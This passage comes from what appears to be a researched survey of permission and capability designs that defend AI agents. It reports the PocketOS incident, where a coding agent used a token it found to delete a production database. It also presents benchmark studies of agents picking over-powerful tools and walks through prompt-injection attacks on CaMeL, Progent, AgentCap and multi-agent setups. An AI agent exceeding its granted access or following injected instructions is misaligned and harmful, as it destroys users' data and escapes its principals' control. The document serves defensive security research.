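4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. This took nine seconds.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data that weekend, within 30 minutes of contact between Railway's chief executive and Crane.

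Crane and Railway disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that he had no warning that this one could delete a volume. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. But he conceded that the "path of least resistance" had produced a token with more access than the work required.

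These narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab did not describe any that limited the holder to managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment alone might still have let the agent delete the database. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, but these were for outside applications that act for a user.

Some critics thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to the news site Information Age. But the agent could read the developer's files, including one that contained the token, so it had the authority to delete the production database, although nobody had meant to grant that.

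The deletion happened even though Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive actions that no one had requested. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rest of the account does not depend on it. Railway has since changed its programming interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, whichever token the request used.

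### Surveys and measurements

Most figures on agents' excess access come from companies that sell remedies for it. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reported on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders commissioned by Cequence Security. "Out of scope" could cover both trivial and serious events, though 29 percent of respondents reported a measurable effect on their organization. While 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7 percent set up agents with least privilege.

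*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar gap in a larger survey of 1,100 decision-makers. Most respondents considered limiting AI's access more important than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without approval, and similar shares had seen one reach data it should not have or start an unapproved action. Many organizations do not review permissions before deploying agents. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) cites a study by Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. It found that only 43 percent of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

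Most measurements of permission use are of people rather than agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. It found that 96 percent of the permissions went unused over 90 days, though some of these may be for yearly tasks. Oso, which sells permission systems for agents, argues that the unused permissions matter because most companies let agents inherit their users' permissions by default. Tokens also tend to outlast their purpose, as the one at PocketOS did. A study by the security company BlueFlag found that 99 percent of access tokens for code repositories never expire (Pogorelec, *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, 2026).

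These studies show what access agents may receive, but not whether agents use more than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any one of which could complete the task. In one scenario, the task was to change an employee's manager. Three ordinary tools did this through the normal personnel process, while the other three bypassed it, for instance by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

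Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. The rates ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4 percent for Qwen3-30B. They also noticed that the original count was lenient, because each ordinary tool worked on the second try and a model never needed a powerful one, even after all three had failed once. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18 percent of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3 percent.

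Errors made the two Qwen3 models in the study much more likely to use a powerful tool. When every tool worked the first time, they used one in only 6 to 8 percent of scenarios. The agent at PocketOS also used a more powerful credential after a failure.

### The case for broader grants

Granting an agent fewer permissions can make a task fail, because the agent may lack one it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which permissions a task needs from the user's description of it. A stricter setting reduced unnecessary grants but raised the rate of missing permissions from 21 to 27 percent. Part of the problem was that the permission for reading databases did not distinguish harmless data from sensitive data. That permission accounted for 34 percent of the remaining unnecessary grants, weighted by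 severity.

An agent can ask the user for any permission it lacks, but each request takes the user's attention. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to miss the ones that aren't. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells tools for containing attacks, told Zorz that organizations do not want to disrupt the work that made an agent useful. He said they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

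Broad grants of authority would matter less if models used spare authority responsibly, and some evidence suggests they can. The best models in the scenario tests rarely chose a powerful tool too early. Yang and colleagues also trained smaller models to prefer weaker tools, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of such choices from 64.9 to 27 percent with little loss of general ability. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably have this effect. It made Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to refuse those requests, but its rate of choosing powerful tools too early rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

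Caution can also make an agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks in the October tests, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. When prompted to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after an error, it completed 32 percent, so some of the earlier failures came from giving up too soon.

Other evidence suggests that better models will not be enough. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark without attackers, found that current leading models tended to choose more powerful tools than necessary, partly because they preferred tools that required fewer arguments. PocketOS had used what Crane called the best model on sale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes tests that deliberately allowed internet access, in which some agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

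Average error rates are also a poor measure of how well a model resists attack. A model that makes fewer mistakes will cause fewer accidents like the one at PocketOS, but an attacker can look for the inputs on which it still fails. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. Mallory can keep rewording the message until one version works. But if Alice's token does not permit sending mail, the mail service will refuse the request every time.

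## Capability designs for AI agents

Mallory's attack fails if Alice's token does not permit sending mail, but Alice will sometimes want the agent to send it. Some part of the system then has to decide which messages may go to whom. Designers have put that decision in a program written before the agent reads anything, a policy written for each task, a programming language's type checker, or a broker between the agent and its tools.

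### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. A *privileged* model plans the work from the user's request but never receives mail, files or web pages. A *quarantined* model reads that material but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) used the following example to explain a flaw that DeepMind had found in his proposal.

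A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Under CaMeL, the privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
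document = fetch(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

Each `extract` line calls the quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record with every value of where it came from and who may read it. Suppose Mallory can edit the notes, and has replaced Bob's address with another one and added an instruction to forward the user's mail:

1. The privileged model writes the program without seeing the notes, so Mallory's instruction cannot add a forwarding step.
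2. The interpreter fetches the notes and records that they come from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model returns Mallory's address. Whatever the notes tell it to do, it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records that `address` and `title` come from the notes, and that only certain people may read `document`.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that requires the recipient to be one of those people. Mallory is not, so it refuses or asks the user.

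Under Willison's original proposal, the document would have gone to Mallory, because the proposal protected the plan but not the address. Mallory can still interfere under CaMeL by changing the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read. Step 5 then succeeds, and Bob receives the wrong file.

CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they do not themselves permit anyone to use a resource. They are closer to the labels that Rajani and colleagues used to track where each value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the method mathematically and shows that changing untrusted input cannot affect any value that passes a policy's test for trusted data.

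Planning before reading makes some work harder, because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the exact format of the results to every tool's description. Even then, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents cooperate on professional tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

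*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models does not help when the untrusted material specifies the steps. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests, the privileged model cannot write the program without reading the email.

### Policies written for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a system for such requests. Progent lets an ordinary agent read as it works, but checks each tool call against a policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, the work might go as follows:

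1. The first policy permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy model proposes rules that permit reading mail and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model narrows the posting rule to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
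4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the policy model is fooled, it proposes a rule that permits sending mail, but this too needs approval.
5. Without approval, Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox. The agent can still post the summary.

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, to check whether a policy change adds permissions. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one allows. Even if the model that writes the policies is fooled, it therefore cannot add a permission without approval.

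The solver can check whether a change makes a policy more permissive, but not whether the change is appropriate. Text in an email leads to proposals for new permissions in both steps 2 and 4, but the user wants only the ones in step 2. Whoever approves the changes has to recognize which ones the user wants.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, addressed this by restricting which source may supply each part of an action. In their system, IntentCap, the user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool descriptions supply the form of each call, and the results of earlier calls supply data.

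In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue in a named GitHub repository. A language model drafts a *lease*, which permits the agent to create one issue and then expires. Before the agent can use the lease, an ordinary program checks that the repository's name comes from the user's request. The issue's text may come from the PDFs. If the lease names an attacker's repository because of hidden text in a PDF, the program rejects it. The check also catches accidental errors, such as the agent mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

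Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they treated all four sources as one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence for keeping the sources separate. However, they did not measure attacks on a complete working agent or attacks designed to defeat the labelling, and left both to future work. A drawback of the strict rule is that Alice's email could not choose a new destination even if the user wanted it to.

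### Types that show what code can use

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs in Scala, whose compiler can track capabilities. Their system, TACIT, compiles each piece of code before running it and rejects code that could break the rules. The code can access files, run commands and use the network only through a small library.

In Scala's experimental *capture checking*, the type of a function lists the capabilities it can use. A function that takes text and returns a number has the type `String -> Int` if it uses none. If it also sends the text through a network connection called `web`, its type is `String ->{web} Int`. TACIT wraps confidential data in a container called `Classified`, whose `map` method accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

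```
report.map(text => text.length)
report.map(text => { web.send(text); text.length })
```

The compiler accepts the first line and rejects the second. The first line's result also stays in the container, so the agent cannot learn even the report's length.

The agent can still work with a report it cannot read. Its code can pass the report to a separate, trusted language model on the user's computer, which returns a summary in another `Classified` container. When the code prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The company that runs the agent's main model never receives the report.

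Types also limit how long the agent can keep a capability. TACIT grants access to a directory for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to return the capability, or a function that uses it, from the block. Earlier object-capability languages did not let global objects give access to files. Scala can allow this because it tracks capabilities, so any function that uses such an object must show this in its type. Scala programmers therefore do not have to pass every capability through a long series of calls, as Midori programmers had to.

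Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, including prompt injections, direct requests for secrets and requests that impersonated an administrator. Neither model leaked a secret with `Classified` containers, but without them Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 1.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 8.4 percent. Writing Scala had little effect on the agents' performance. In simulated customer service, all three models tested completed slightly more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without it.

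The protection covers only data that someone has marked as classified. It also ends when the agent starts an external command, because the compiler cannot check the program that runs. TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands instead, and its designers recommend adding an operating-system sandbox. An agent might also leak a little information through the time its code takes to run.

### Brokers and signed tokens

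An agent can keep its usual language and tools if another program checks each call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put two checks between the agent and its tools. A policy engine decides whether to permit a call and issues a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the call. If Alice asks an agent to pay a bill, the process works like this:

1. The agent asks to use `send_money`, gives the recipient, and declares its purpose as `pay_bill`.
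2. The policy engine checks that this purpose is permitted, that the agent already holds a token for reading the balance, and that the new right would not form a forbidden combination with its others.
3. It checks that the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as Alice's request.
4. If every check succeeds, it signs a token for one payment within 30 seconds.
5. The gateway checks the signature, the time, the agent and the action, then makes the payment.

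If an attacker has hidden a different recipient in an old transaction record, step 3 fails. The declared purpose gives little protection by itself, because the model supplies it and a hijacked model can declare `pay_bill` too.

AgentCap's policy engine and tokens resemble the access lists and capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's layered design. An agent can give a sub-agent a token for the same action and resource, but as with a macaroon, each transfer can only keep or tighten the limits on time and number of calls.

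AgentCap also reacts to suspicious behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call reduces the score by 30 percent. The third such call lowers it to 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens. This contains a hijacked agent, but an attacker who cannot steal money might still stop Alice's agent from working by provoking three refusals.

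*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) uses a broker to keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. Normally an agent gets such a secret from a file or a setting, so it can reveal the secret as well as use it. With CapSeal, the agent instead asks the broker for a handle that permits a particular kind of request, such as posting a message of a specified form to one address. The agent then sends the broker the handle and the message. The broker checks both, adds the secret, sends the request, and removes credentials from the reply. A copied handle doesn't work outside the agent's current session.

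For commands on remote computers, CapSeal fixes the machine, the user and the permitted form of the command. It also checks the machine's cryptographic identity, in case someone has redirected the connection.

If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a broker, the agent could not have found it in a file, and a handle for managing domains would not have let the agent delete a volume. But somebody would have had to write that narrow permission, and an agent with a broader handle could still have deleted the volume.

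A broker controls the calls that reach a tool, but not what the tool's code does. Running each tool as a WebAssembly component could limit that too.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested several of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks in an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 cases. In one case, the user wants to send two colleagues feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contains an instruction to send a malicious link to someone else. AgentDojo records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

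| Defence | Model | Attack success, without → with defence | Tasks completed, without → with defence | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same | Shi and colleagues, 2025 |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 45.6% → more than 5.1% | 73.6% → 59.6% | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026 |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | same study |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | same study |
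| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – → 0% | – → 1.4 to 53.8%, by setting | Odersky and colleagues, 2026 |
| TACIT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – → 0% | – → 40.0 to 64.3%, by setting | same study |
| CaMeL | o4-mini-high | – → one attack | – → 62.5 to 81.4%, by setting | same study |
| TACIT | o4-mini-high | – → one attack | – → 47.6 to 68.6%, by setting | same study |
| CaMeL, several agents | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → – | Peters-Gill and colleagues, 2026 |
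| CaMeL, several agents | GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 86.6% → – | same study |
| CaMeL, several agents | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% | 69.1% → – | same study |

A dash means the table has no figure. Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured task completion with their defences in place. It generally fell, but much less for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models, than for GPT-4.1. Figures from different studies cannot be compared directly. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that recommended a different hotel, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put them back. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao counted completed tasks during attacks, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues counted them without attacks and divided the tools among several agents. GPT-5.4 also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may help explain why it did so much worse than GPT-5.5 without a defence.

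The 2026 study compares AgentCap and Progent on the same cases with the same model, but the way their policies were written favours AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's by hand after reading descriptions of the test's tasks, while a model had to write Progent's during each run.

Odersky and colleagues described TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed more tasks than CaMeL in two settings and fewer in the other two. With o4-mini-high, it completed fewer in all four, including 52.9 percent of office tasks against CaMeL's 81.4 percent. In the one attack that succeeded against TACIT, the agent booked the correct hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another, which hardly counts as a failure of TACIT's rules.

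To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically. The resulting 1.0 percent attack success rate therefore depended on how often the policy model was fooled, and was not a test of Progent's formal guarantee. When the first policy was left unchanged, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. Careful human approval reduced the rate to zero.

Resisting fixed attacks may also be weak evidence that a model can withstand determined attackers. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in its test without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warned against treating this as immunity. They noted that in a large exercise where attackers could adapt their methods, every leading model tested had failed at least some of the time.

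### Permitted actions with harmful contents

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hid dangerous tools from an agent until a task needed them and a trusted source had authorized them. An agent that only had to summarize a message never saw the tools for sending or deleting mail. As Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledged, this does not prevent the agent from passing harmful arguments to a tool it is allowed to use, so an attacker can still choose what the agent does with that tool.

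The origin checks in CaMeL, IntentCap and AgentCap address some of these cases, but only for arguments that a policy covers. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o used arguments its policy did not protect, or values from a source that nobody had labelled untrusted. Others only changed what the agent told the user, which required no tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes the same gap in Progent.

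Sometimes the dangerous part of a request has to come from untrusted material. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a log of failed tests. The agent may take the path of the broken file from the log, but it should not treat the log as approval for a change or as grounds to run a command on the production database. The content of the repair is harder to control, because it may depend on the log and will also change how the software behaves.

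Santos-Grueiro's system requires separate authorization for each sensitive field, for the exact change, and for carrying out the action. In a test of 400 coding episodes, no unauthorized action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Someone still has to write the program that decides which changes are acceptable, and an authorized repair can be wrong.

Untrusted data can also affect which of a plan's existing steps run. If a CaMeL program pays an invoice whenever the notes mark it as approved, someone who can edit the notes may be able to trigger the payment without adding a step. Rajani and colleagues had described a similar weakness in capabilities.

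### Chains of allowed steps

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, although they can depend on where the call's arguments came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that such policies cannot naturally express. An agent handling an incident for a security team must have an open ticket throughout and must resolve or escalate it before finishing. An agent that stops early breaks this rule without making any single call that violates it.

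Because CaMeL writes the whole program first, CaMeLoT can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of the steps that could follow one another, then uses a model checker, which searches every possible path for a violation. If a plan could disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the model checker returns the path on which this happens. The planning model uses that path to correct the program before the agent calls any tool. To keep the search finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

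An agent that chooses each step after seeing the previous result has no complete plan to check. AgentCap instead forbids an agent from holding certain rights together, such as reading confidential records and contacting outsiders. This could prevent the combination that exposed private repositories on GitHub, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need both rights.

### Sub-agents

Sub-agents can undo CaMeL's separation of instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicants' database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider:

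1. The database agent returned the records without showing them to its privileged model.
2. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarize them. It put the summary into a request to the notification agent, asking it to send the text to Julie.
3. The notification agent treated the entire request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the injected instruction and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

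Each agent followed its own program correctly, but untrusted data from one became a trusted instruction to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, some request will cause this problem in any such hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in their version of AgentDojo worked this way.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The design stopped every attack in the test. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

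All these agents ran without data policies, so the tests did not measure CaMeL's protection against a false email address. Multi-CaMeL passes a record of each value's origin between agents so that such policies could still work.

A system also has to limit the rights that a sub-agent receives. Zhang (2026) describes *Agent libOS*, a program that runs long-lived agents. An agent can start sub-agents or write new tools for itself, but doing so doesn't expand its rights over existing files and services. It can pass on only the rights it has, or narrower ones. Seeing a tool's description does not give an agent permission to use the tool.

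### Mistaken policies and tired users

A policy can be wrong whether a person or a model writes it. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues thought people would also struggle to tell them apart unless they already knew which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that used this knowledge stopped every attack.

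People also make mistakes when writing rules that interact. A program that checks AgentCap's policies found that one customer-service policy could never let an agent delete a customer's record, because it required the agent to have another right first but forbade combining that right with deletion. This mistake only blocked legitimate work, but a policy can just as easily permit too much.

Willison was nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies, because after two decades in application security he still hadn't fully worked out AWS's permissions. CaMeL's designers acknowledged that users must specify and maintain policies and may tire of approving actions. Progent reduces the number of approval requests, since only 6 percent of its policy changes on AgentDojo added permissions. Zhang limits the damage from a careless approval by also requiring the agent to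 hold the necessary capability.

A powerbox could avoid some of these requests. If the user picked Bob from an address book when giving the task, the system would have a trusted address and would not need one from the notes. The user would have to know at the start that Bob was the recipient, so this would not help with a to-do list the agent had yet to read.

### Agent platforms in 2026

Widely used agents still relied mostly on simpler controls. In March 2026, Odersky and colleagues described two common ones: lists of permitted or forbidden paths and commands, and requests for the user's approval. They noted that people often gave coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot access to a whole project directory, which might contain secret keys. Neither control can stop an agent from reading a key in one permitted step and revealing it in another.

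The Model Context Protocol, which many platforms use to connect agents to tools, bases its authorization on OAuth. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that its November 2025 specification covers access to a server and tokens tied to a particular resource. The specification does not set standard rules for the purpose of each call, the origin of its arguments, or combinations of rights that an agent must not hold.

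Outside researchers have made some of the newer designs available as add-ons to these platforms. TACIT runs as a tool server that Claude Code and Copilot can use without modification. Progent has extensions for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and for OpenAI's Agents SDK. For finished products, Progent can also run as a proxy that intercepts calls to outside tools, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent.
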